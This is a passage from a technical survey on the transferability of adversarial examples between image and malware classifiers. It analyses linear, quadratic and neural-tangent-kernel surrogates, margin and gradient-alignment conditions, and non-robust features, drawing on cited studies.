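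With all ten digits, the attacker picks a target class and uses the sign of the difference between the two class means. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, this left the linear model with 2% accuracy and the convolutional network with 66%. The attack also worked on DREBIN, a collection of Android programs to classify as malware or harmless. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of the 1,000 binary features lowered accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a network.

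Networks tend to rely less on such class statistics later in training. When Belrose and colleagues matched each pixel's distribution to another class's, without matching the correlations between pixels, the effect was strongest around 512 training steps and lasted until about 4,000. A class-mean attack may therefore work less well on networks trained for longer.

### The pseudo-linearity condition

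A shift in pixel space doesn't have to carry over to a model that uses more complicated features. To work out when it does, Tramèr and colleagues write every model as

$$f(x) = w^\top \phi(x) + b,$$

where the sign of $f$ gives the predicted class and $\phi(x)$ is a list of features. For the linear model the features are the pixels, for the quadratic model they include products of pixels, and for a network they are the outputs of the last hidden layer. Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the class means of these features, and let $\Delta$ be the cosine between $w$ and $\delta_\phi$. The four models have $\Delta$ between 0.51 and 0.79. Every linear or quadratic model without a positive $\Delta$ had low accuracy on this task.

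The perturbation changes the features by

$$\phi(x + r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^\perp,$$

where $\delta_\phi^\perp$ is perpendicular to $\delta_\phi$ and has the same length. The features are pseudo-linear in $r$ if this change lies mostly along $\delta_\phi$. In other words, moving an image towards the other class's average picture must also move its features towards the other class's average features. The theorem requires

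$$\mathbb{E}[-y\alpha] \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}|\beta|.$$

The 1 comes from the average margin. When the classes are equally common, the bias cancels and $y f(x)$ averages $w^\top\delta_\phi$. If $\beta = 0$ and $-y\alpha$ averages 1, the shift lowers this average to zero, so the images can't all stay on the correct side. Movement along $\delta_\phi^\perp$ might raise the margin again, and the last term allows for the worst case.

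The proof underestimates that worst case. It bounds the cosine between $w$ and $\delta_\phi^\perp$ by $1-\Delta$, but the correct bound is $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$. If $\Delta = 0.6$, this cosine can be as large as 0.8, not 0.4. For the quadratic model, with $\Delta = 0.51$, the correction raises the factor in front of $\mathbb{E}|\beta|$ from 0.96 to 1.69. Tramèr and colleagues report that the linear model, the quadratic model and the fully connected network meet their condition, but they don't give the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the last two might not meet the corrected condition. The linear model meets both versions whenever $\varepsilon \ge \|\delta\|_2$, because its $\beta$ is zero.

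If the condition holds and $\Delta$ is much larger than the model's error rate, the theorem guarantees that the shifted images fool the model "with non-zero probability". This guarantee is weak for any one model because it doesn't specify how many images succeed, but it covers every sufficiently accurate classifier that uses the same features, regardless of its training method. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that any accurate pair of linear and quadratic classifiers for 3s and 7s will share adversarial examples. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the convolutional network doesn't meet it and still misclassifies many shifted images.

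### Two pixels that separate the models

The same paper then constructs a task on which attacks don't transfer. On the ordinary digits, the linear and quadratic models both exceed 98% accuracy, and fast gradient attacks of length 4 transfer between them at a rate above 60%. To create the new task, Tramèr and colleagues add a pattern to two pixels at the centre of each image and allow those pixels to take negative values. The two pixels have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, which follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule from logic.

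Call the two values $p_1$ and $p_2$, each equal to $a$ or $-a$. If both permitted sign combinations are equally common within a class, each pixel averages zero in both classes, and no weighted sum of the two separates 3s from 7s. Their product separates the classes perfectly:

$$p_1p_2 = \begin{cases} -a^2 & \text{for a 3,} \\ \phantom{-}a^2 & \text{for a 7.} \end{cases}$$

The linear model therefore relies on the shape of the digit, while the quadratic model can rely on the product. Both remain vulnerable. An ordinary fast gradient attack fools the linear model by changing the digit's other pixels, but it leaves $p_1p_2$ intact, so the quadratic model still answers correctly. Reversing the sign of one centre pixel fools the quadratic model and doesn't affect the linear one. (The paper describes flipping the sign of both pixels, but that would leave the product unchanged.)

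An attacker can fool both models by combining the two changes. If the attack on the linear model has length 4 and $a = 1$, reversing one centre pixel adds a perpendicular change of length 2, and the total length is only $\sqrt{16 + 4} \approx 4.5$. Shared adversarial examples therefore exist close by in the XOR task, but attacking either model alone doesn't find them. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share adversarial perturbations, if the images come from a suitable generative model. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding them.

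A linear surrogate computed from the target's weights would have the same problem, because it misses the product of the two pixels, as in the earlier example $f(x) = x_1x_2$. Natural digits contain no such artificial pattern, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has a similar property.

### Counting adversarial directions

On ordinary digits, attacks transfer often partly because each image has many adversarial directions. To find the 44 perpendicular directions per image mentioned earlier, Tramèr and colleagues used a linear model of the loss. Suppose the loss has gradient $g$ and must rise by $\gamma$ to cause an error. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient raises it by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, so the attacker needs only the fraction

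$$q = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2}$$

of the greatest possible rise. (The paper prints this fraction upside down.) The largest number of perpendicular directions that each achieve it is $1/q^2$, rounded down and limited by the number of pixels. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the squared components of $g$ along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than $\|g\|_2^2$. If the gradient step raises the loss four times as much as necessary, there are 16 such directions.

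They tested the directions on the networks themselves, with perturbations of length up to 5:

| Pair of networks | Adversarial directions on the source | Directions that transfer | Random mixtures that fool the source | Random mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The counts are averages over images, and the most vulnerable images had more than 200 directions. Even so, 44 directions are under 6% of the 784 dimensions.

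For the convolutional pair, only about one direction in seven transfers, but most random mixtures of the directions do. The way the directions are constructed may explain the difference. Each of the $k$ directions has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the gradient, about a quarter when $k = 15$, but an equal mixture of all of them points along the gradient. Mixtures with positive weights are therefore closer to the gradient direction than any single direction is. If two networks have similar gradients but differ in other respects, mixtures should transfer better.

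For the malware data, where features are either present or absent, the researchers searched for separate groups of at most ten features to flip. They found at least one successful group for 89% of the programs and 42 on average, of which 22 also fooled a second network. Flipping ten random features caused no more errors than leaving the program unchanged, so the number of changes doesn't explain the result.

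### Overshooting the surrogate's boundary

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. They moved from each test image along a straight line and measured how far they had to go before each of two models changed its prediction. The difference between these two distances is the inter-boundary distance. They repeated this for lines towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, and a random point in another class's region.

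For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either one. This held in all three kinds of direction, and for logistic regression (a linear classifier) as well as for networks. For example, in the direction of the nearest image of another class, the logistic regression boundary was about 4 from the image, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary. However, the gaps between boundaries were much larger when the adversarial direction came from a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that separates one digit at a time from the rest.

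In the adversarial direction, a network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image. The gap between that boundary and a second network's averaged 0.32, or 0.63 if the second network was trained on adversarial examples. The sums, 1.96 and 2.27, are both far below the attack's budget of 5, so the attack goes well past the surrogate's boundary and usually crosses the other network's too.

An attack that stopped just past the surrogate's boundary would fail whenever the other model's boundary was further away. An attack with a large budget can go well past the surrogate's boundary, so a high transfer rate is weak evidence that the two models are alike. With a budget of 5, the attack would still succeed if the other model's boundary were three times as far from the image as the surrogate's. Comparing the smallest successful perturbations would test a surrogate more strictly.

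### From networks to linear models, and back

To explain this closeness, Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary neural networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. They tested this by computing adversarial examples on a maxout network, whose hidden units each return the largest of several weighted sums. They gave these examples to a linear softmax classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a learned centre. They checked how often each model chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network.

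| Model | Error rate under FGSM attacks on the model itself, budget 0.25 | Same wrong digit as maxout, all maxout errors | Same wrong digit, when both models err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout | 89.4% | | |
| Linear softmax | 99.9% | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF | 55.4% | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The linear softmax model also erred on about 65% of the examples that the maxout network misclassified, and the RBF model erred on about 29% (the third column divided by the fourth). The linear model therefore makes many of the maxout network's mistakes and usually gives the same wrong answer.

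The agreement is less conclusive than it looks, because some digits resemble each other more than others and any two reasonable classifiers should therefore share more mistakes than chance predicts. Uniformly random errors among the nine wrong digits would coincide 11% of the time. Digit resemblance may account for part of the RBF network's 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the RBF network's agreement to a linear component in that network, which also predicted the softmax model's answer 53.6% of the time. They claim only that a significant share of the shared mistakes fits their hypothesis.

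The experiment also runs in the opposite direction from a surrogate attack, because it computes the examples on a network and tries them on a linear model. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos found that the direction matters. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) first proves that all linear classifiers that correctly separate the same training set share an adversarial direction. The proof uses the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary stays furthest from the training images. Its weight vector has the form

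$$w^* = \sum_i a_i y_i x_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i a_i y_i = 0.$$

Suppose another linear classifier, with weights $w$ and bias $b$, classifies every training image with a margin of at least $m > 0$. Then

$$w^\top w^* = \sum_i a_i y_i\,(w^\top x_i + b) \;\ge\; m\sum_i a_i > 0.$$

Adding the bias does not change the sum because the $a_i y_i$ add up to zero. Moving an image along $-y\,w^*$ therefore lowers the margin of every such classifier at a constant rate and eventually causes an error, although the theorem does not limit how large the change must be.

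For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, nonnegative output weights and a positive threshold, the inputs labeled $-1$ form a convex region. The direction from any $-1$ training image to any $+1$ training image leads out of this region for every such network that classifies both correctly. The same holds for linear classifiers. But an input in a convex region may stay there however far it is moved along $w^*$. Charles and colleagues construct a dataset and a ReLU network for which this happens.

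They then trained 50 networks and 50 linear SVMs, each on 10,000 randomly chosen MNIST images, and attacked them with PGD at $\ell_\infty$ budgets up to 0.4. Attacks computed on the networks worked much better against the SVMs than random noise did, but attacks computed on the SVMs worked only slightly better than random noise against the networks.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found a similar contrast. An SVM misclassified 91.43% of attacks computed on logistic regression, but a deep convolutional network misclassified at most 38.27% of attacks from any type of model tested. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) found transfer in the easier direction, from a deep network to simpler models, on photographs. Attacks on VGG16 reduced the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers that use hand-designed edge features,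 including linear SVMs, by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value.

These results seem to conflict with the transfer rate above 60% between linear and quadratic models, and with the class-mean shift that pushed a fully connected network's accuracy below chance. Architecture probably explains part of the difference, since the convolutional network was also the most resistant to the shift. The linear model also matters, because its weights need not point along the class-mean difference. The digit classifier that Belrose and Rigg attacked is fully connected with a single hidden layer, so attacks from a linear model trained only on labelled digits could rival those from their approximant.

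### Polynomials that fail at the same inputs

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) explains transfer between polynomials without assuming that the models are nearly linear. Its explanation builds on the difference between pointwise and uniform convergence. A sequence of functions converges pointwise if the error at each fixed input goes to zero, and uniformly if the largest error over all inputs goes to zero. A classifier that converges only pointwise can become accurate almost everywhere and still have large errors at inputs that change as the sequence continues.

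Their example has one input between 0 and 1 and two training points, with 0 labelled negative and 1 labelled positive. Using Bernstein polynomials of degree $n$ as features, the maximum-margin classifier is

$$f_n(x) = x^n - (1-x)^n,$$

which changes sign only at $x = 0.5$. Chebyshev polynomials span the same functions but give a different maximum-margin classifier. At degree three it works out as

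$$g_3(x) = u\,(2u^2 - 1), \qquad u = 2x - 1.$$

This also classifies both training points correctly, but it changes sign at about 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. It labels 0.9 positive, 0.8 negative and 0.4 positive, while $f_3$ gives each of these the label of the nearer training point. Higher degrees add oscillations.

To explain transfer, Barati and colleagues look for inputs where the loss is high on average over a family of classifiers. For Chebyshev polynomials, these inputs lie close to a grid that depends on the degree but not on the particular polynomial, so different polynomials in the family tend to fail at the same inputs. Training on this grid also removes the oscillations, whereas evenly spaced points left them in place at degree 30, even when there were far more than 30 points.

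The explanation didn't extend to multilayer networks. For a network with two inputs and random weights, the researchers compared the inputs where the network's own loss is high with those where the average loss over the units of its last hidden layer is high, and found very different patterns. They conclude that their framework explains why adversarial examples exist in such networks but not why they transfer between architectures. One small untrained network is weak evidence for a negative conclusion, but it also gives no reason to extend the polynomial result to multilayer networks.

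The oscillations matter less for the surrogates of degree one and two, because along any straight line through image space a linear score difference changes sign at most once and a quadratic one at most twice. But the gap between average and largest error still affects these surrogates, which is one reason a high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee a good attack.

### How much transfer the data can produce

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues varied the data while keeping the type of model fixed. Each input has one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The models have two linear layers with fewer hidden dimensions than classes, so they have to represent the classes by overlapping directions. In the paper's illustrated example, seven classes share two dimensions,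 like seven arrows in a plane.

The best $\ell_2$ perturbation for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is proportional to $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, where $W_e$ is the first layer's weight matrix and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the class vectors in the last layer. The perturbation therefore depends on which vectors lie close together. If the inputs are independent, training from different random initial weights can place the vectors in different orders. Correlations between inputs restrict the order, because a network makes fewer errors if classes that are often active together interfere less.

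Over 45 pairs of models for each kind of data, the average transfer rate was 5% with independent inputs, 33% when the inputs came in correlated pairs, and 98% when a correlation pattern covered all the classes. The data alone caused these differences, and no model had access to another's weights or answers. The task is artificial, but Stevinson and colleagues also found that image classifiers trained from different random starting weights arrange their classes in similar ways.

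Digits have strong regularities of this kind. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows two logistic regression models that learned similar weights from different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s, and therefore have similar adversarial examples. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, for linear models in general, transfer depends directly on how similar the models are.

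A successful attack from a polynomial surrogate therefore does not necessarily show that the polynomial copied the network. However, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* notes that transfer improves when an attacker trains the surrogate to imitate the target's outputs instead of training it on separate data.

Even if attacks from Belrose and Rigg's approximants clearly outperformed attacks from polynomials trained on the digit labels, this would be evidence only about the network's outputs. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that two networks can compute exactly the same function through different internal representations. Every attack on the input of one network then also works on the other.

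## What decides whether a surrogate's attack fools the original network

An attack on the surrogate also fools the original network if the two models' outputs are close enough at the altered image, even if the models don't compute the same function. A high $R^2$, similar gradients and a smooth surrogate make this closeness more likely, but none guarantees it.

### How far past the boundary the attack must go

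A model's margin at an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} s_k(x).$$

The model misclassifies the image when the margin is negative. Write $\hat m$ for the surrogate's margin, and suppose the two margins differ by at most $\eta$ at the altered image $x^*$. Then

$$\hat m(x^*) < -\eta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m(x^*) \le \hat m(x^*) + \eta < 0,$$

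so the attack transfers. If every score is off by at most $\tau$, the margins differ by at most $2\tau$. An error that shifts all the scores equally makes no difference.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If $\eta = 0.5$ and the surrogate's margin is $-0.1$, the network's margin could be from $-0.6$ to $0.4$, so the attack may or may not work. DeepFool stops as soon as the prediction changes, which leaves almost no room for error in the surrogate. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, instead look for the altered image within the budget that the surrogate misclassifies with the highest confidence.

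The error $\eta$ usually grows as the image moves. Suppose the margins differ by $\eta_0$ at the clean image, and their gradients differ by a vector of length at most $\kappa$ along the way. After a step of length $\varepsilon$, the margins differ by at most $\eta_0 + \kappa\varepsilon$. If the surrogate's margin falls at a constant rate $G > \kappa$, the attack is certain to transfer once

$$\varepsilon > \frac{\hat m(x) + \eta_0}{G - \kappa}.$$

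With $\hat m(x) = 1$, $\eta_0 = 0.2$, $G = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.4$, a step of length 1 reaches the surrogate's boundary, but the guarantee requires a step of length 2. If $\kappa$ is as large as $G$, no step length gives a guarantee. For long steps, an error in the surrogate's slope therefore matters more than an error in its value at the clean image.

### What a high R² leaves open

If a surrogate has an FVU of 5% for the difference between two class scores, its typical error is $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ standard deviations of that difference. At most 5% of inputs from the fitting distribution can have an error above one standard deviation, since otherwise the mean squared error would exceed 5% of the variance. If altered images followed the same distribution, pushing the surrogate's score difference one standard deviation past the boundary would fool the network at least 95% of the time.

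An attack searches for a point where the surrogate's margin is as low as possible. This margin is the network's margin plus the surrogate's error, so the search favours points where the error is large and negative, which are the points where the surrogate wrongly predicts success. We can infer little about these points from a small average error, because the attack doesn't draw its images from the distribution used to compute that average.

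$R^2$ can also be high because both models are accurate. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, illustrate this point about correlation with a thought experiment. Two classifiers produce outputs close to 0 or 1, and their errors are independent. If each is right on 99.5% of inputs and the noise around 0 and 1 is negligible, using one to predict the other gives an $R^2$ of 0.96. Yet both are wrong on only about one in 400 of the inputs that at least one misclassifies.

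Real class scores vary within each class, so the example doesn't explain away Belrose and Rigg's result. But it is a reason to measure the FVU separately for each digit, which would remove the part of the fit that comes from telling the digits apart. Engel and colleagues also use a misclassification coincidence rate. Among the inputs that at least one model gets wrong, this is the fraction on which both give the same wrong answer.

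Even a surrogate that fits well within each class can have the wrong slope. For a ReLU with a standard normal input, the quadratic approximant misses 3% of the output's variance but 18% of its mean squared slope. The linear approximant misses 27% of the variance and 50% of the mean squared slope. Differentiating a degree-$k$ term of the Hermite expansion multiplies its variance by $k$, so the high-degree terms that a low-degree surrogate leaves out make up a larger share of the mean squared slope than of the variance.

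### Gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues work out how much an error in the gradient costs the attacker. Let $g$ be the gradient of the network's loss at the clean image and $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best step against the surrogate's linear model is $\varepsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|_2$. To first order, it raises the network's loss by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

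where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack of the same length raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. The surrogate's attack therefore needs $1/\cos\theta$ times the length to have the same effect. With a cosine of 0.3, that is about 3.3 times.

A cosine of 0.3 is much better than chance. A random direction among 784 pixels typically has a cosine of about $1/28$ with the gradient, so an attack along it would need to be 28 times as long as a direct attack. Many experiments allow budgets several times larger than a direct attack needs. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, the budget was about three times the average distance to the boundary, so a cosine of 0.33 would be enough for an image at that distance.

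Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the surrogate's attack depends only on the signs of its gradient $\hat g$. Let $q$ be the share of $\|g\|_1$ that comes from pixels where $\hat g$ has the same sign as the original network's gradient $g$. The surrogate's attack then achieves a fraction $2q - 1$ of the direct attack's gain. To reach a fraction of 0.3, the signs have to match on pixels that account for 65% of $\|g\|_1$.

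A wide ReLU network with random weights and no biases gives an estimate of how closely a polynomial approximant's gradient aligns with the true gradient. At any input, about half of the hidden units are active, and the true gradient is the sum of their weight vectors. The linear approximant's gradient is the sum of all the units' weight vectors at half strength. With standard normal inputs, the cosine between the two gradients is about $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, so an attack along the approximant's gradient must be 1.4 times as long as one along the true gradient to have the same effect. The quadratic approximant's gradient weights each unit's vector by $0.5 + 0.40z$, where $z$ is the unit's pre-activation. This raises the cosine to about 0.90 and lowers the factor to 1.1. Training correlates the weights with one another, so these figures don't carry over directly to a trained classifier.

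Alignment can be far worse at the same $R^2$ if images hardly vary in some directions. Suppose the network's score difference is $w^\top x$, where $w$ is a unit vector and the images have variance 1 along it. The surrogate instead computes $(w + \delta u)^\top x$, where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $w$, and the images' variation along $u$ is uncorrelated with their variation along $w$. The table shows how large the error $\delta$ can be if the FVU is 5%.

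| Variance of the images along $u$ | Size of the error $\delta$ | Cosine between gradients | $\ell_2$ length needed, relative to a direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 0.0001 | 22 | 0.045 | 22 |

In the last row, the surrogate explains 95% of the variance but is almost useless for a gradient attack. Belrose and Rigg's closed-form method avoids this problem for a linear network, since it recovers the weights exactly if the covariance matrix is invertible. Fitting a surrogate by gradient descent could leave an error along $u$, because such an error barely affects the fit. The quadratic approximants for MNIST rely on fine-tuning by gradient descent, so they are worth checking for this error, especially at the nearly constant pixels near the border.

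To test the theory, Demontis and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The cosine between two models' gradients correlated with the similarity of the perturbations computed on them. It also correlated with the error rate under a transferred attack divided by the error rate under a direct one. Both correlations were statistically significant.

A researcher who derives a polynomial from the network's weights can compute this cosine because both gradients are available, but an attacker without access to the network can't. Computing it at every MNIST test image would show where the polynomial's attacks should work before anyone runs them.

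### An analytic surrogate that isn't a polynomial

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) provides another surrogate with a formula. It comes from a Taylor expansion of the network in its weights $w$, not in its pixels:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0)^\top (w - w_0).$$

This function is linear in the weights, but it is still nonlinear in $x$ because $\nabla_w f$ depends on the image. The kernel $\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x)^\top \nabla_w f(x')$ measures how strongly a training step on image $x'$ changes the output at $x$. For an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights and a small learning rate, the kernel stays constant during training. With squared loss, and apart from the network's random output before training, the final predictor is

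$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\Theta(x, x_j), \qquad \alpha = \Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,Y,$$

where the $x_j$ are the training images, $\Theta(X, X)$ is the matrix of kernel values between them and $Y$ holds their labels. An attacker can differentiate this formula with respect to $x$. That requires the training data and the architecture, but not the trained weights.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer learns. If $\rho$ is the cosine between two images, its kernel is

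$$\Theta(x, x') = \|x\|\|x'\|\,\rho\left(\frac12 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{2\pi}\right) = \|x\|\|x'\|\,\big(0.25\rho + 0.159\rho^2 + 0.027\rho^4 + \dots\big).$$

For images of equal length, the first two terms are a linear and a quadratic function of the pixels. At $\rho = 1$ they make up 82% of the kernel, and the remaining 18% equals the share of the mean squared slope that a quadratic approximation of ReLU misses. Kernel regression can amplify the smaller terms to fit the training labels, so the predictor may be further from quadratic than the kernel.

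Tsilivis and Kempe trained three networks for each dataset, with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units. They attacked the networks with a single sign step computed from either the network or the kernel, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10's cars and planes. The two attacks lowered accuracy by similar amounts throughout training and eventually reduced it to zero. Networks with different random starting weights had very similar gradients, which clustered around the kernel's gradient.

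Engel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that in Tsilivis and Kempe's own plots, the cosine between the kernel's gradient and the network's falls during training. They therefore judge that the infinite-width limit is a poor surrogate for a network under attack, and they add an experiment of their own with a different design:

| | Tsilivis and Kempe | Engel and colleagues |
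|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Infinite-width formula | Extracted from each trained network |
| Surrogate | Kernel regression | SVM |
| Network | Two layers, 1,000 or 10,000 ReLU units | Three layers of 100 sigmoid units |
| Training | Squared loss, full-batch gradient descent | Cross-entropy loss, AdamW |
| Task | All ten MNIST digits, cars against planes | MNIST 1s against 7s |
| Attack | One sign step | Seven steps of PGD |
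| Main comparison | Network's accuracy under the kernel's attacks and under its own | Errors of both models as the budget grows |

The SVMs were much more vulnerable than the networks, and as the perturbation budget grew, the two models' error rates rose differently under several kinds of attack. In the margin condition, $\eta$ grew with the size of the perturbation. But the experiment didn't use the infinite-width kernel, and its networks were far narrower than the theory assumes. It therefore doesn't directly test Tsilivis and Kempe's claim, which covers only wide networks with small learning rates.

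A simpler explanation for the dispute over the plots is that, with a large budget, the surrogate's attack can remain equally effective even as the cosine falls. If a direct attack could succeed with a third of the budget, a surrogate with a cosine of only 0.4 would still fool the network. Once both attacks have reduced accuracy to zero, accuracy can't be used to tell which gradient is better. Tsilivis and Kempe's results support using the kernel to generate attacks at those budgets, while Engel and colleagues' objection is about how faithfully the kernel describes the network.

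One could settle the question by computing both kernels for the same networks and measuring the smallest budget at which each kernel's attack succeeds. Repeating this for wider networks would show whether fidelity improves with width, as the theory predicts. Testing a third kernel, cut off after its quadratic term, would show how much of the attack comes from the low-degree terms.

Engel and colleagues also trained kernel surrogates on the network's own outputs instead of the true labels. This generally lowered the rank correlation between surrogate and network. They suggest that using the true labels gives the surrogate the same optimisation problem as the network. The result shows that imitating a network doesn't always produce a more faithful surrogate, but it concerns clean images, so it doesn't contradict the finding that imitating a target can improve transfer.

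### Simple surrogates and smooth ones

A surrogate can also fail because its loss is too irregular, since an attack may climb to a narrow peak that exists only in that surrogate. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with an adversarial example that stops working when the same kind of model is trained on different data. They measure the problem by calculating how much the loss at an image varies between surrogates trained on different samples.

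They trained each target on 5,900 images of 8s and 9s and each surrogate on another 5,900, and repeated the experiment ten times. The surrogates were linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, SVMs with an RBF kernel, and networks with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. Each had a weakly and a strongly regularised version, where regularisation is a penalty on large weights.

At an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, attacks from the strongly regularised version transferred significantly better for all five kinds of model. The strongly regularised models also had less variable losses. Their attacks changed the digits more visibly, because the surrogates' decision boundaries were further from the images. Attacks from surrogates trained on 1,180 images transferred about as well as attacks from those trained on all 5,900.

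The results for linear SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers apply directly to polynomials of degree one, although these models learned from labels and not from the target's weights. RBF SVMs and ReLU networks aren't polynomials, so their results apply to quadratic surrogates only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable in one respect, because for Gaussian inputs the quadratic approximant describes a smoothed version of the network, and smoothing removes narrow peaks.

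The argument about variation between training sets applies less well to Belrose and Rigg's method, because the network's weights and the input distribution fully determine their linear approximant, which doesn't learn from a separate sample. But if a ReLU network has many narrow peaks, an attack computed on the approximant could bypass them. Similarly, Demontis and colleagues found that poisoning attacks, which alter the training data, sometimes did more damage when computed on a surrogate than on the target itself.

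Regularisation also changes the direction of a linear surrogate's attack. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the weights of a ridge classifier are

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x, z],$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the pixels and $z$ is the label. For large $\lambda$, the weights point along $\mathrm{Cov}[x, z]$, which for two classes is the direction of the difference between the class means. In the earlier two-pixel example, where $x_1 = z + n$ and $x_2 = n$, the weights are proportional to $(1 + \lambda, -1)$. Their cosine with the class-mean difference is 0.71 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.89 at $\lambda = 1$ and close to 1 at $\lambda = 10$.

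This may help explain why Charles and colleagues' attacks from linear SVMs barely transferred to networks, while Tramèr and colleagues' class-mean shift did. A weakly regularised linear model can put large weights on directions in which images hardly vary, and a network may not be as sensitive to those directions. The two experiments also differed in norms and architectures, so a proper test would vary only $\lambda$. Adding the same penalty to the formula for $\beta$ would make the surrogate a less accurate description of the network, but might make it a better source of attacks on other networks.

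How well an attack transfers also depends on the target. In Demontis and colleagues' tests, more weight decay made a network's input gradients smaller and lowered its error rate under attack. Random forests combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient, but attacks computed on most other models fooled them even with small $\ell_2$ perturbations. One tree classified a digit by checking whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On Android malware, where the attack could change only a few features, the forests were much harder to fool. A successful transfer may therefore be due more to a weak target than to a good surrogate.

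### Features that the data make useful

These conditions do not explain why separately trained models have similar gradients. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the cause lies in the data, and that any model trained for accuracy learns to use the non-robust features in images.

Tsilivis and Kempe give a version of the definition in terms of accuracy. For two classes, a feature is a function $\phi(x)$ whose sign predicts the label. It is useful if its predictions are more accurate than always guessing the more common class, and non-robust if an attacker can reduce its accuracy to nearly zero within the budget.

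Ilyas and colleagues supported the hypothesis by altering training images to fool a network and giving them labels that looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary test images better than chance, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in clean images.

Non-robust features can be simple. Suppose each of 784 pixels is brighter by 0.02 in one class and darker by 0.02 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. A single pixel is barely informative, but the sum of all the pixels classifies 99.7% of images correctly. Changing every pixel by 0.04 reverses the difference and lowers the accuracy to 0.3%. A linear surrogate can represent this feature exactly, so even a low-degree polynomial can learn non-robust features.

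The NTK provides a way to look for such features in an actual classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe decompose the matrix of kernel values between training images into eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. This splits the prediction into a sum of features:

$$f(x) = \sum_i f^{(i)}(x), \qquad f^{(i)}(x) = \lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x, X)^\top v_i v_i^\top Y.$$

They then measured each feature's accuracy with and without an FGSM attack on it. Features with large eigenvalues tended to be robust, and a wide network learns them first. Many later features were useful but not robust, and their gradients looked like noise. The top five features were fairly similar across seven architectures. On cars and planes, one seemed to respond to an image's dominant colour and another to horizontal edges.

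Keeping only the robust features didn't produce a good robust classifier. It gave some robustness on cars and planes, but on the ten MNIST digits no selection of features made the classifier both accurate and robust.

This evidence is mixed for low-degree surrogates. Tsilivis and Kempe associate robust features with slowly varying functions, which a linear or quadratic approximant captures best. Its attacks might therefore miss the network's most fragile features and require larger changes. But the kernel's linear part ranks features by how much the images vary along them. A linear function of a direction with little variation gets a small eigenvalue, and a small change can overwhelm it. A linear surrogate could find such weaknesses but would miss those that depend on products of many pixels.

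Ilyas and colleagues' experiment could be repeated by using the polynomial to push each training digit towards a wrong class, relabelling the digit with that class, and training a new network on the results. If this network classified clean test digits well, that would show that the polynomial's perturbations contain features that help with ordinary classification. The experiment would need a control that shifts each digit towards the mean image of the wrong class instead, because a shift towards the average 7 contains information about 7s.

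### Features that share dimensions

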